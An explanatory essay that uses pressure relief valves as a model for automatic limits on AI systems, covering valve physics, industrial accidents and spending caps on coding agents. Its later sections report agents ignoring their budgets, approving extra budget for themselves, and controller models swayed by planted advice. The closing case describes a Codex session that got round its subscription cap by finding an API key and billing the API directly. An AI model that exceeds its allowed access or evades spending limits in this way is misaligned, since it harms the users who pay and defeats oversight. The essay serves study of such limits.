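# Relief valves as a model for automatic limits on AI systems

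## How a relief valve works and what an AI limit would have to copy

A pressure relief valve is a safety device on a boiler, tank or pipe that opens by itself when the pressure inside reaches a preset value, lets out part of the contents, and closes once the pressure has fallen far enough. People who build and run AI systems use similar automatic limits. A program tracks some number while the AI system works, and when the number passes a preset value, the program stops the system's output, withdraws its computing resources or blocks its next action. The valve is an attractive model for such limits because it acts quickly without supervision, and because engineers have had two centuries to learn how it fails. Whether it is a good model depends on why it works on steam.

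In the early 19th century, faulty safety devices often led to boiler explosions on ships and locomotives, and engineers developed the first safety relief valves in response, according to *Introduction to Safety Valves*, a tutorial by the steam equipment maker Spirax Sarco. The European standard for these valves defines a safety valve as one that works automatically, uses no energy except that of the fluid itself, keeps the pressure from exceeding a predetermined safe value, and recloses when normal conditions return. The plain spring-loaded type therefore needs no sensor, electricity or operator. Ball (2016), in *Pressure Relief Device Inspection*, calls relief devices the last line of defence against overpressure and warns that they are not pressure control devices. Burner controls and control valves keep the pressure normal from minute to minute, and a relief valve that opens every day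 indicates a problem elsewhere.

### From closed to open and back

In a spring-loaded relief valve, a spring holds a disc down over a nozzle that leads up from a steam vessel. The steam pushes up on the disc with a force equal to its pressure times the area it acts on, F = P × A. Suppose that area is 2 square inches and the valve should open at 100 pounds per square inch (psi). At that pressure the steam pushes up with 100 × 2 = 200 pounds, so the manufacturer compresses the spring until it pushes down with 200 pounds. At 99 psi the steam pushes up with only 198 pounds, and the disc stays down. At 100 psi, which engineers call the set pressure, the forces balance, and any further rise lifts the disc. In terms that fit any automatic limit, the pressure is the reading, 100 psi is the set point, and the lifting of the disc is the trip.

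A valve with only a disc and a spring would open badly, because the rising disc compresses the spring, which then pushes back harder. If a small lift adds 10 pounds to the spring's force, the pressure has to reach 105 psi to hold a 2-square-inch disc at that height, and go higher still to raise it further. The remedy is a rim around the disc, which encloses a small space called the huddling chamber. Spirax Sarco credits Charles Retchie with an early form of it in 1848.

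*Pressure Relief Valve Basics* (Cheong, 2023) describes how the valve opens. When the pressure is within 1 or 2% of the set value, a little steam seeps past the seat into the chamber. The gap at the chamber's outer edge is narrow, so pressure builds up there and acts on a larger area than the seat alone. The disc then jumps off the seat with a "pop", and the sudden flow past the rim pushes it higher.

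That extra area is also the reason why the valve does not close at the pressure at which it opened. Say the steam acts on 2.15 square inches once the disc is up. At 100 psi the upward force is now 215 pounds, enough to overcome the spring even with the added 10 pounds of compression. For the disc to settle back against a spring force of 200 pounds, the pressure has to fall until P × 2.15 = 200, which gives 93 psi. The gap between the opening and the closing value is the blowdown, and engineers express it as a percentage of the set pressure:

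blowdown = 1 − (seat area ÷ open area) = 1 − (2 ÷ 2.15) ≈ 7%

The calculation leaves out the forces of the flowing steam, which also help to hold the disc up in a real valve. Manufacturers therefore do not rely on area alone, but also fit a threaded ring around the nozzle that changes the shape of the huddling chamber. Raising the ring makes the valve pop open sooner and more fully, but the pressure then has to drop further before the valve reseats. Lowering the ring shortens this blowdown, but the valve then needs a higher pressure to open fully, so a designer of spring valves has to trade easier opening against a shorter blowdown.

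A programmer who writes a limit for an AI system does not face this tradeoff. The program can store a trip value and a reset value as two unrelated numbers, or a trip value alone. This flexibility is an advantage over the spring, but it also means that the programmer never has to think about the reset value, whereas a relief valve has a blowdown even if nobody specified one.

### How far over and how far under

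A relief valve does not pass its full flow the instant it trips. The pressure must rise further above the set pressure before the valve discharges at its rated capacity, and this further rise is called overpressure. The general term is overshoot, meaning how far a reading goes past the set point before the limit takes full effect. The usual overpressure allowances below come from Spirax Sarco and from Flow Safe's *Pressure Relief Valve Technical Manual*, which tabulates the code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME).

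| Service | Overpressure | Blowdown | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gases and steam, general practice | 3–10% | usually under 10% | Spirax Sarco |
| Liquids, general practice | 10–25% | up to 20% | Spirax Sarco |
| Power boilers, ASME code | at most 3% | at least 2%, or 2 psi for settings up to 100 psi | Flow Safe |
| Pressure vessels, ASME code | at most 10%, or 3 psi if that is more | no minimum | Flow Safe |

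Some valves fall well outside these blowdown figures. Flow Safe gives a blowdown of 5–10% for adjustable valves and 30–40% for most valves with a fixed blowdown. By contrast, a boiler code in the records of the Wisconsin Legislature caps the blowdown of ordinary boiler valves at 4%, or at 4 psi for valves set at 100 psi or below. The 7% valve in the worked example would close at too low a pressure for that service. To meet the cap, its maker would have to cut the open area from 2.15 to about 2.08 square inches.

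Together, the two boiler rules set both a minimum and a maximum blowdown. A boiler valve set at 100 psi should close between 96 and 98 psi. Closing below 96 would waste steam without improving safety, while closing above 98 would leave the pressure so near the set point that the valve might reopen at once.

Every pressure vessel has a maximum allowable working pressure, and engineers normally set the relief device at that value. According to PetroWiki's *Relief valves and relief systems*, a reference page for petroleum engineers, the pressure may rise above that value during a discharge by up to 10% if one valve protects the vessel and 16% if several do. The vessel therefore has to survive a higher pressure than the one at which the valve acts, so the set point must be below the pressure at which damage begins.

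The operating margin is the distance between the normal reading and the set point. ASME's guidance, as Flow Safe reports it, recommends a margin of at least 5 psi for valves set up to 70 psi, 10% from 71 to 1,000 psi, and 7% above that. For the valve in the example, this means running the boiler at 90 psi or less. Valve Magazine's *Operational Basics of Safety Valves* gives a looser limit for keeping the seat tight, 95% of the set pressure. With a 7% blowdown, 95% would be too high, because the valve closes at 93 psi and would stay open indefinitely if the boiler's controls brought the pressure back only to 95. The normal reading therefore has to be below the reset value as well as the trip value.

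### Chatter and the discharge pipe

Chatter is the rapid opening and closing of a valve, and it can wreck the seat. The most common cause is a pipe between the vessel and the valve that is too long or too narrow. Suppose steam loses 8 psi to friction as it flows through such a pipe. When the boiler reaches 100 psi, the valve opens and steam begins to flow. The pressure at the valve's inlet drops to 92 psi, although the boiler is still at 100. The valve shuts because the inlet pressure is below its closing value of 93 psi. With no flow there is no friction loss, so the inlet pressure returns to 100 psi and the valve opens again.

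To prevent this, the codes limit the inlet pressure loss to 3% of the set pressure. With a loss of 3 psi, the inlet would be at 97 psi, and the valve would stay open until the boiler pressure fell to about 96 psi. PetroWiki describes a worse variant, in which the natural frequency of the inlet pipe is close to that of the valve's moving parts. Once this resonance starts, only removing the pressure stops it, and the valve may break before anyone can shut the plant down.

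An oversized valve can chatter too, because it releases fluid so fast that the pressure drops briefly and then climbs again. Engineers who need a large capacity therefore often fit several smaller valves, with the first set to open at the vessel's maximum pressure and the rest about 5% higher. A minor upset then opens only the first valve, and the others open if the pressure keeps rising.

The friction case matters to anyone designing a limit on something other than steam. Opening the valve lowers the pressure at the point where it is measured, and that lower reading makes the valve close even though the boiler is as full as before.

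The discharge pipe, or relief route, can also make the limit unreliable. Any pressure in the outlet pushes on the back of the disc. In a conventional valve, according to Flow Safe, this raises the set pressure by the same amount, so 10 psi in the outlet can make a 100 psi valve open at 110 psi. Plants often connect many valves to one large pipe that leads to a flare or a vent, so the discharge from one valve raises the outlet pressure of the others. PetroWiki's rule for conventional valves is to keep total outlet pressure below 10% of the lowest set pressure on the shared pipe. Valves with a bellows or a balanced disc tolerate up to 40% but cost more. Without a closed system, the end of the pipe should point away from people and let flammable gas thin out to a safe mixture within about 120 pipe diameters.

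### Popping open and opening by degrees

The valve in the example pops fully open. Other valves open in proportion to the overpressure. The pop type is mainly for gases and steam, and the gradual type is mainly for liquids.

Pop action keeps the overshoot small but loses more of the vessel's contents. Because the valve stays open until the pressure has fallen to the reseating value, it discharges the amount that caused the upset plus whatever the vessel holds between the set and reseating pressures. A valve that opens gradually loses much less and lets the operator run the plant closer to the set pressure. A small auxiliary valve, or pilot, can control the main valve so finely that the blowdown, the gap between the set and reseating pressures, is practically zero. But the simplest gradual designs have a large overshoot. Flow Safe describes valves that use a weight instead of a spring and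 need twice the set pressure to open fully.

A rupture disk is a relief device made of a thin plate that bursts at a chosen pressure and leaves the pipe open until somebody fits a new one. Because it does not close again, it has no blowdown and cannot chatter. It also has no seat to leak. But every burst, including a needless one, ends the batch.

### Why the valve works on steam

The valve's reliability depends on two conditions. The first is that the valve responds directly to the pressure that could burst the boiler. A boiler bursts when the pressure inside it strains the metal beyond its strength, and the valve opens when the same pressure overcomes a spring and lifts a disc. Nobody has to estimate the danger from a separate measurement, so the valve opens even if the pressure gauge in the control room is broken.

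Even for a relief valve, pressure is an imperfect measure of danger. It measures the strain on the vessel, but the danger also depends on how much strain the vessel can take. According to PetroWiki, a vessel in a long fire may fail below its maximum working pressure because hot metal is weaker. The relief valve would still be closed, as its setting requires, when the vessel burst. Friction in the inlet pipe causes a smaller error. Engineers can accept both errors because they know roughly how large each one is and when it arises.

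The second condition is that the contents do not react to the valve. Water heats and boils in the same way whether or not the boiler has one. Steam in a boiler with a valve set at 100 psi does not level off at 99, or strain the shell in a way that leaves the disc unmoved. The contents can still be active. Boiling water produces the pressure that the valve acts on, so an AI system is not unusual merely because it generates the quantity that someone measures. Once the valve opens, the falling pressure makes very hot water flash into more steam, but this follows from the temperature and pressure in the same way every time, so the engineer can calculate it in advance and choose a large enough valve.

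### Three Mile Island and T2 Laboratories

Relief valves can fail even where both conditions hold. On 28 March 1979, pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island Unit 2, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, and the pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose. According to the preliminary chronology in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), a relief valve opened at 2,255 psi within six seconds. It should have closed at 2,205 psi, a blowdown of about 2%, and the pressure had fallen to that level within 15 seconds of the pumps stopping. But the valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped as steam. Control room instruments indicated that the valve was closed, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The panel light showed only that the control system had sent the command to close. *Nuclear Reactor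 Partial Meltdown* (Marsh, 2023) concludes that such a signal is not an adequate proxy, or stand-in, for the valve's position. Operators isolated the valve after about 2.3 hours, by which time the core had begun to overheat, and part of it melted.

A second proxy made the accident worse. The plant had no gauge for the water over the core, so the staff inferred it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the system's pressure. Because the valve on top of that tank was open, the indicated level rose while the system was losing water. Operators concluded that there was too much water and shut off one emergency pump after about four and a half minutes and another after ten and a half. The tank that collected the valve's discharge also failed to contain it when its rupture disk burst after 15 minutes. An automatic pump then moved the radioactive water to another building, where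 some of it overflowed. Gas from this water was the main source of the release outside the plant, which was small and had no detectable effect on health. Afterwards the NRC required plants to show the actual position of relief valves in the control room, as its *Task II.D* records.

At T2 Laboratories, a chemical manufacturer in Jacksonville, Florida, the relief system worked as its owners had set it but could not relieve the pressure fast enough. On 19 December 2007, the company was making a fuel additive in a 2,450-gallon reactor with a working limit of 600 psi and a rupture disk set at 400 psi. The cooling failed, the reaction ran away, and the reactor exploded with the force of 1,400 pounds of TNT, killing four people and injuring 32. *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes laboratory tests that repeated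 the recipe in small sealed cells and showed two reactions. The intended one gave off heat at about 350°F. Above 390°F, the sodium began to react with the solvent, and the pressure rose by about 32,000 psi per minute. At that rate, pressure goes from 400 psi to 600 psi in less than half a second. The CSB judged it unlikely that a relief device of any size, set at 400 psi, could have saved the reactor once the second reaction had begun. A disk of the same 4-inch size set at 75 psi probably would have, by letting the mixture boil off its heat during the first reaction.

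This finding doesn't fit well with ordinary practice. According to PetroWiki, a relief device need not be set below the vessel's maximum working pressure, except to correct for outlet pressure. That is sound for a vessel of steam, but at T2 the right setting was about an eighth of the maximum working pressure. It depended on how long the process would stay slow enough for a 4-inch pipe to carry off the excess, not on the strength of the steel. The operators controlled the reactor at about 50 psi during this step, so a disk set at 75 psi would still have left a workable margin.

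A recent accident shows the opposite error in sizing. In November 2024 a vent valve failed shut on a reactor at a caramel colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky. The emergency relief system opened at 75 psi, the vessel's maximum working pressure, but the sugar inside was decomposing faster and faster. The pressure reached at least 237 psi before the vessel burst, killing two workers. The relief system would have had to be four times larger to prevent the explosion, according to the CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026). In both explosions the reading was accurate and the chemicals did not behave differently because of the relief device, but the owners had not found out how fast their process could produce pressure.

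### What an AI limit can read and what it can cut off

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Companies that sell access to models usually bill by the token. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line. The model writes a command, an ordinary program runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write the next command. Agents can change files, spend money and send messages, so a fault can do damage before a person has read anything the model wrote.

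The surrounding program can easily count many things: tokens used, money spent, minutes elapsed, commands run. It can also pass the text to a classifier, a second model that scores how likely the text is to be harmful. Developers with access to a model's inner workings can measure the numbers it computes between reading its input and writing its output, and can cap some of them. When a limit is reached, the program can cut off an answer partway, refuse to pay for more computing, withdraw a tool, or pause the work and hand it to a person. Refusals, pauses and handovers are the relief routes of an AI system, and they can back up much as a shared discharge pipe does. If a hundred agents hand their doubtful cases to the same two reviewers, some cases will have to wait or will get only a quick look.

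These limits vary in how well they meet the two conditions. A spending cap meets the first if the danger is a large bill, because it measures the harm itself. If the danger is that an agent will delete a company's records, the cap is a poor proxy, since the command that deletes them may cost a fraction of a cent. The second condition is harder to meet. A model produces the text that a classifier scores, and a developer may have trained the model against that classifier, or a user may have asked for wording that scores low. An agent's instructions may mention its budget. In each case, the presence of the limit can change the reading without changing the danger. Steam does not respond to the presence of a valve in this way. This is the valve's main weakness as a model, more than the fact that the system produces its own reading. The evidence on how often the problem occurs, and how severe it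 is, differs between kinds of limit.

*Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) is an early statement of the general idea. Manheim argues that machine learning runs far faster than people can think, and that requiring a person to approve each decision removes the benefit of that speed, which is a large part of the reason for using it. One alternative is a provable envelope. For example, a self-driving car may drive as it likes provided it stays far enough behind the car in front to stop in time, even if that car brakes as hard as physically possible. If all cars obey such rules, one can prove that they never collide.

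Another alternative is the circuit breaker, which stops a system when some quantity passes a limit and requires no model of how the system works. Manheim's example is the cap on price movements in financial markets. He thinks a circuit breaker gives much less assurance than a provable envelope because its limit is unrelated to the dynamics of the system, and he points out that trading programs still manipulate markets in some ways despite the cap. A relief valve is as simple as a circuit breaker and also requires no model of the boiler, but the pressure it responds to is so closely tied to the way boilers fail that it gives close to the assurance of a provable envelope. An AI limit that copied the valve's simplicity, but did not measure something as closely tied to failure, would only be a circuit breaker.

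Manheim's own proposal, the dynamic safety envelope, lies between the two. Software monitors changes in the system's circumstances, and people adjust the limits more slowly. For example, an opponent could feed crafted messages to a program that bans automated propaganda accounts and learns from live data, until it bans accounts of the opponent's choosing. A statistical test for sudden shifts in the data could make the program stop and wait for review, or exclude the suspect data from its training. A regulator or an industry body could run the envelope in place of the system's owner. Manheim knew of no existing system of this kind in 2018 and called the idea a stop-gap. He was writing about narrow machine learning and set aside more general AI as beyond the technology of the time, so the paper does not cover a system that can read about its own limits.

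Some physical systems allow a much tighter limit on an AI. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a system that supervises the pilot of an F-16, human or AI. It computes the set of all states from which the aircraft can still return to normal flight without breaking a safety requirement, and tracks how near the aircraft is to the edge of that set. Far from the edge, the pilot's commands pass unchanged. Closer in, the system acts like a valve that opens gradually, blending the commands with a prepared backup manoeuvre in a proportion λ that runs from 0 (all pilot) to 1 (all backup). Its set point marks the last place from which recovery is possible rather than the place where the harm occurs, and this idea applies beyond aircraft. The reactor at T2 was probably still recoverable at 75 psi and probably past saving at 400. Engineers can work out that boundary for an aircraft from the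 laws of flight, but nobody has an equivalent set of laws for an agent with a command line.

### Six questions for any automatic limit

The mechanics of the valve, and its failures, come down to six questions that apply equally to a boiler and to an AI system.

1. What is the reading? For the valve it is the pressure at its inlet, which is very nearly the danger itself. Where the reading is a proxy, one has to ask how the proxy and the danger can come apart, as the pressurizer level and the water over the core did at Three Mile Island.

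2. Who produces the reading? In a boiler, heated water does. For an AI limit it may be the model, its user, an attacker or an independent instrument, and each has different reasons, or none, to keep the number low.

3. How does someone choose the set point? A vessel has a tested strength from which to work backwards, with a correction for how fast the process can run away. Few AI limits have anything like a tested strength, and a set point may come from past experience, from a budget or from a guess.

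4. Where does the excess go? Steam goes up a pipe, away from people. A task that an agent had half finished when the limit tripped also ends up somewhere, with a reviewer, with the user or in a broken state.

5. What resets the limit? The valve closes when the pressure has really fallen, unless friction in the inlet pipe has lowered the reading by itself. A limit on tokens per minute is open to the same fault. Pausing an agent brings its rate to zero at once, whatever the agent was about to do, and if a low rate is all that the reset requires, the agent carries on where it left off.

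6. Which other routes stay open? Steam can leave only through an opening or through a break in the wall, but people can close the way to the valve. Many plants have a hand-operated isolation valve between the vessel and the relief valve so that staff can carry out repairs, and one that somebody forgets to reopen leaves the vessel with no protection. ASME's boiler code prohibits such valves. Its code for other pressure vessels allows them, normally locked open, and requires an authorised person to stand beside the valve for as long as it is shut.

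## Token and spending limits on coding agents

A coding agent reads, writes and tests software. Companies limit its spending because nobody can predict the bill exactly, and because a small fault, such as repeatedly retrying a failing command, can go on for hours. The limit is usually a budget cap, enforced by a program that counts tokens or dollars as the agent works and intervenes when the total reaches a preset figure. When the danger is a large bill, this cap is about as close to a relief valve as an AI limit gets.

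### What the cap counts

A run is one task from the first model call to the last. Microsoft, describing a cost-control system of its own called TokenOps, gives the cost of a run as a sum over all its calls:

cost of a run = Σ (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Input tokens usually make up most of the bill, even though providers charge less for text they have just processed. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the program resends the whole task history each time. If every step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, the 50th call sends 100,000 tokens, and the first 50 calls together send 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million. A run of 100 steps sends 10.1 million, about four times as many.

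*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of running eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults with tests that check each repair. Every model tried every fault four times. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases runs on the same fault differed 30-fold. Accuracy peaked in runs of intermediate cost, and in the most expensive runs the models often viewed and edited the same file repeatedly. Human experts' difficulty ratings only weakly predicted how many tokens a run used.

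The set point is hard to choose because the cost of a software repair isn't known in advance. A cap low enough to stop a runaway agent early will also end some runs that were about to succeed.

Token counts are also an unreliable measure of spending. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the text that tools returned to an agent raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to look for the missing text. A company concerned about spending should therefore track it in dollars.

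Several parties can track a coding agent's spending. The model's provider knows the true charges but usually adds them up by account or access key. A gateway, a program that sits between the customer's software and the provider, can refuse individual requests, but according to Microsoft it cannot link requests from the same run, especially if the run uses several keys or providers. TokenOps attaches a run identifier to every call and records the costs in one shared ledger. A monthly cap can stop a runaway if the provider cuts off traffic partway through the month, as some do, but one bad run can use up everybody's allowance before then. Microsoft overstates the problem when it argues that a monthly cap cannot stop a runaway at all because the total becomes known only after the run has finished.

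### Alerts and stops

OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes two controls that customers can set. A spend alert sends a notification when spending reaches a chosen amount, but requests continue. A hard spend limit makes further requests fail with a 429 error. To set a hard limit, the customer has to enter an amount and turn on a switch labelled "Enforce a hard limit". With the switch off, the amount works like a red line on a pressure gauge, which helps only if somebody is looking. An older discussion on the company's forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes earlier guidance that a project's monthly budget was only a threshold for alerts and that requests continued past it.

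Anthropic also offers both an advisory and an enforced limit. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes the advisory one, in which the model receives a running countdown of its tokens and should use it to finish its work in an orderly way. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes the enforced one, in which Anthropic's servers track the cost of a session and pause it at the cap.

A program can also intervene in stages. When a run has used about 80% of its budget, TokenOps switches to a cheaper model and instructs the agent to answer from what it already has. If the longest possible answer to the next call would exceed the remaining budget, TokenOps lowers the limit on the answer's length or stops the run. At the cap, it blocks all further calls. In Microsoft's own trial of 27 runs, the average cost fell from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents, and the share of runs that succeeded within the cap rose from 67% to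 96%. The trial is small, but the rise in successes suggests that much of the money saved had been spent on loops.

Stopping an agent completely at its limit leaves the task half finished and cannot undo what the agent has already done. *The Budget Cap That Fires After the Action Already Shipped*, a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, points out that a gateway typically checks the budget between model calls, but a single model response can call for several actions. An agent may think at length, then send an email, confirm a booking and close a customer's complaint before the next check stops it. All three actions use almost no tokens. The post proposes a second budget that weights actions by how hard they are to undo, so that an agent near its token cap could still run a harmless search but not email a customer.

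### Overshoot from late counting

OpenAI warns that its hard limit does not act instantly, so spending can slightly exceed it. The exact cost of a call is known only when the call ends, and until then the counter is out of date.

Suppose a team caps spending at $100 and runs 20 calls at a time, each costing up to $2. The program adds a call's cost to its total only when the call finishes, and it keeps starting new calls while the total is below $100. When the total is just below the cap, the 20 calls in progress may cost up to $40 more. The team could therefore spend almost $140, an overshoot of almost 40%, compared with the usual 3–10% for a steam valve.

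One remedy is to trip early:

trip value = cap − (calls in flight × highest cost per call) = 100 − (20 × 2) = $60

This keeps the bill under $100 but usually leaves part of the allowance unspent. If a typical call costs 50 cents, the 20 calls still running when the limit trips add about $10, and the work stops with $70 spent. The other $30 is stranded budget, which is money the team was willing to spend but couldn't because of the limit.

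The alternative is to reserve money before each call. The program sets aside $2, runs the call, records the true cost of 50 cents and releases the other $1.50. A new call may start only if recorded spending, current reservations and the new $2 total no more than $100. All 20 calls can run at once until recorded spending passes $60. At $80 only ten can run, and at $98 only one. The work slows as spending nears the cap, much as a gradual valve opens in proportion to the pressure, and at most $2 remains unused at the end. That hardly matters for a large cap, but with a cap of $5, the program would refuse new calls once recorded spending passed $3, and nearly 40% of the money could go unused.

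*Agent libOS* (2026), which describes software for running agents under such controls, distinguishes a preflight check from a reservation. A preflight check rejects a call that would exceed the remaining budget but sets no money aside for a call that fits. If $2 remains and 20 calls are checked at the same moment, all 20 can pass, even if together they would cost more than $2. A reservation sets money aside for a call and stays in force until the program settles it. If the software cannot tell what the call cost, it charges the full amount reserved.

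*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed incidents of overspending from the public issue trackers of 21 projects that make software for building agents. The largest loss was about $2,150. Another 47 entries record missing budget controls and requests for them. Because Khan searched for overruns, the catalogue shows that they recur in unrelated projects but not how common they are. Retry loops were the largest group, with 27 of the 110 entries, while 11 involved an agent that handed work to several helpers drawing on the same budget. When Khan reproduced this shared-budget fault, spending passed the cap in all 30 trials if the helpers could all read the spending counter before any of them had updated it, but never if a lock let only one helper at a time check and change the counter.

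Microsoft found a related fault in TokenOps. A research agent and a summarising agent shared a $2 budget, but each ran in its own process with its own counter, so together they could spend $4 while every check passed. Moving the count into the shared ledger fixed this. By default, however, TokenOps still reads a local copy and corrects it after each call, because checking the ledger every time adds a delay. As a result, the agents can still overspend by a small amount.

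Splitting the money between agents avoids the shared counter. *Concordat* (2026), another system for building agents, takes a helper's allowance out of its parent's, so the two cannot spend the same dollar. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could raise its own allowance by $10 by giving a helper minus $10. Khan writes the budget in Rust, a programming language whose rules can make it an error to copy a budget or to spend it after giving it away. A program that does either then fails before it runs. Khan found that a four-line Python counter worked just as well for a single agent.

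Reservations have drawbacks. Khan's standard method set aside four to six times what calls actually cost. A method that adapts to past calls lowered the median to 2.11 times, and an exact token count brought it close to 1 but added roughly one to two seconds per call. A large reservation is only a ledger entry on an account that pays in arrears, with no effect until the cap is near, but it ties up cash on a prepaid account. In Khan's example of 1,000 sessions a day at 50 cents each, the standard method would set aside $3,000 to cover $500 of spending. The guarantee also weakens for reasoning models, which produce hidden, billed tokens before they answer. According to Khan, the usual cap on answer length does not limit these tokens, so a call may cost more than the maximum the program assumes.

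Counting spending after it happens can let an agent exceed its cap, while reserving budget beforehand can tie up money the agent needs to finish its work. A company that can easily pay $140 might reasonably accept late counting on a $100 cap. If the cap limits actions with worse consequences than a larger bill, such as payments to strangers or changes to live records, reserving first is worth the delay.

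### Whether agents use a visible budget

A simpler arrangement would be to show the agent its budget and let it economise. Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* describes a 2026 experiment by Ramp Labs, the company's research group. Ramp sells spending controls, so it has a commercial interest in finding that agents need outside supervision.

Ramp set GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, to work on SWE-bench Verified with only a command line and an initial budget of 50,000 tokens per task. The prompt included a live count of tokens used and remaining, and a warning that exceeding the budget would end the run and fail the task. In more than 14,000 messages, from models of several families, no agent mentioned the budget. Success rates, spending and the number of turns hardly changed. Ramp then told the agent that its score would fall as it used more tokens, again without effect. Ramp also offered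 a tool for requesting more budget, which the agent never used in over 5,000 turns.

Next, Ramp made the agent choose between continuing and stopping when it reached the limit. The agent approved more tokens for itself 97% of the time when approval was the default, and 79% of the time when the prompt presented approval and denial neutrally. Neither figure measures how many of the approvals were mistakes. The agent had been told to finish the task, and denial would leave it unfinished, so the agent had little reason to choose denial. But a decision that shifts by 18 percentage points with the wording of the question is a poor safeguard, whether an agent or a person makes it.

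*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that showing agents a running count of their tool calls can improve their accuracy. The agents answered hard questions by searching the web, with a cap on the number of times they could use each tool. The program gave them brief advice at the start on how to behave at different budget levels, and after every tool result it added a note of the calls used and remaining. Accuracy rose for all three models on all three sets of questions, though often by only one or two points. With the counter and a cap of 10 calls per tool, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was as accurate as it was without the counter and with a cap of 100, and it cost 31.3% less.

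However, at the same cap of 10, the agent with the counter spent more than the one without it, 6.8 cents per question against 5.2, and was right more often. Agents without a counter gave up early, and the counter led them to use more of their allowance. Liu and colleagues therefore show that agents can act on a budget they see, but not that seeing it makes them spend less. Counting tool calls may also be easier for a model than judging what its next 10,000 tokens will accomplish.

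In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) tested Ramp's guess that the cause was a lack of any reward for economy in training. They used two small Qwen3.5 models on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Before extra training, the models did badly even though they received their total and remaining budget at every turn. With 36 steps allowed, the larger model completed 37% of tasks within budget and the smaller one 19%.

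Lamb and colleagues then trained the models with rewards that depended on the budget. Under the simplest rule, a run earned 1 for success within budget and 0 otherwise. A harsher rule gave −1 to every run that went over budget, even if it succeeded. The better rules improved both success within budget and the share of runs that stayed within it, including at budgets not used in training. The harsher rule generally kept the most runs within budget but led to fewer successes, perhaps because the agent became hesitant near the limit. No rule kept every run within budget, but the improvement suggests that Ramp's result reflects how companies had trained their models, and later models may well do better.

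In the same experiment, the trained agents made more calls to outside programs per step when they had fewer steps. They made about 1.9 calls per step with a limit of 10 steps and about 1.5 with a limit of 32, while agents trained on success alone made about one. The prompt encouraged this batching, which is a sensible way to save steps. But if an operator used steps as a proxy for how much an agent does to other systems, a tight cap would allow more actions per step than a loose one.

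Other studies have found that models judge their own costs badly. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that most of the models it tested responded to a tool's price but systematically exceeded the budget in their prompt. Bai and colleagues asked models to predict their token use before starting. Every model's predictions were too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs to five models and asked at each step how much more budget the task would need, or whether it had become impossible. In runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used.

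Even these late warnings have some value if an outside program acts on them. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping a run as soon as the model's output labelled the task impossible would save 28–64% of the tokens used in failed runs, but lower the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Asking the model directly, with "impossible" as an allowed answer, apparently draws out information that it does not act on when left to work.

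### A second model as the approver

Ramp responded by taking the decision away from the coding agent and giving it to a second model, the controller. When the agent reached its limit, the program froze it and sent the controller a snapshot of the work: the task, the tokens used, the files changed, and the tests and commands run. The snapshot left out the agent's own opinion of its progress. Approving earned the controller 1 point if the task later succeeded and 0 if it failed, while denying always earned half a point. The expected score for approving therefore equals the probability of success, so the controller should approve whenever that probability is above one half.

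The test set had 100 tasks, half of which would succeed with more budget. Always approving more budget, always denying it or tossing a coin would therefore be right about 50% of the time. Ramp tried six controllers from OpenAI and Anthropic and varied the information it gave them.

| Controller | Snapshot only | Told the true odds | Good advice | Bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56% | 100% | 98% | 6% |
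| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 100% | 84% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 100% | 98% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 100% | 64% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67% | 100% | 90% | 34% |

On 100 tasks, guessing would often score between 40% and 60%, so only Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 clearly did better than chance from the snapshot. Ramp writes that the other four approved almost every time, but its breakdown by type of task implies that they approved only 53–59% of the time. They mainly failed to tell promising work from hopeless work. The perfect scores in the second column show that the controllers could do the arithmetic once somebody had made that judgment for them.

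The last two columns matter more for safety. The advice was a short recommendation from "a colleague", and when it was wrong, five of the six controllers did much worse than chance. Opus 4.6 resisted bad advice but made little use of good advice. So anyone who could insert a sentence into the request could largely decide the outcome. Moving the decision out of the coding agent removes one conflict of interest but does not ensure that the new controller decides well.

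### A bill that the limit did not count

In July 2026 a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, received a large bill and described it on the company's forum in *My codex session hit its subscription limit*. According to the post, the user had divided a large job of analysing images and videos among ten Codex sessions, all paid for by a ChatGPT subscription, and told each to keep working until its part was complete. The user had also told them not to use the ChatGPT website but did not mention the API, the separate service through which programs send requests to a model and pay by the token.

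One session used up its subscription allowance. According to the user, it then wrote scripts that called the API directly, using a key from a settings file several folders above its own. The scripts could also use Google's Gemini, and Google charged for some of the work. OpenAI's billing records showed 1,917 requests and 62.2 million tokens in one day, costing about $453. The account's limit was $600 a month, with alerts at 80% and 100%, but the July bill came to $812.47. An OpenAI employee replied that the company was looking into the case.

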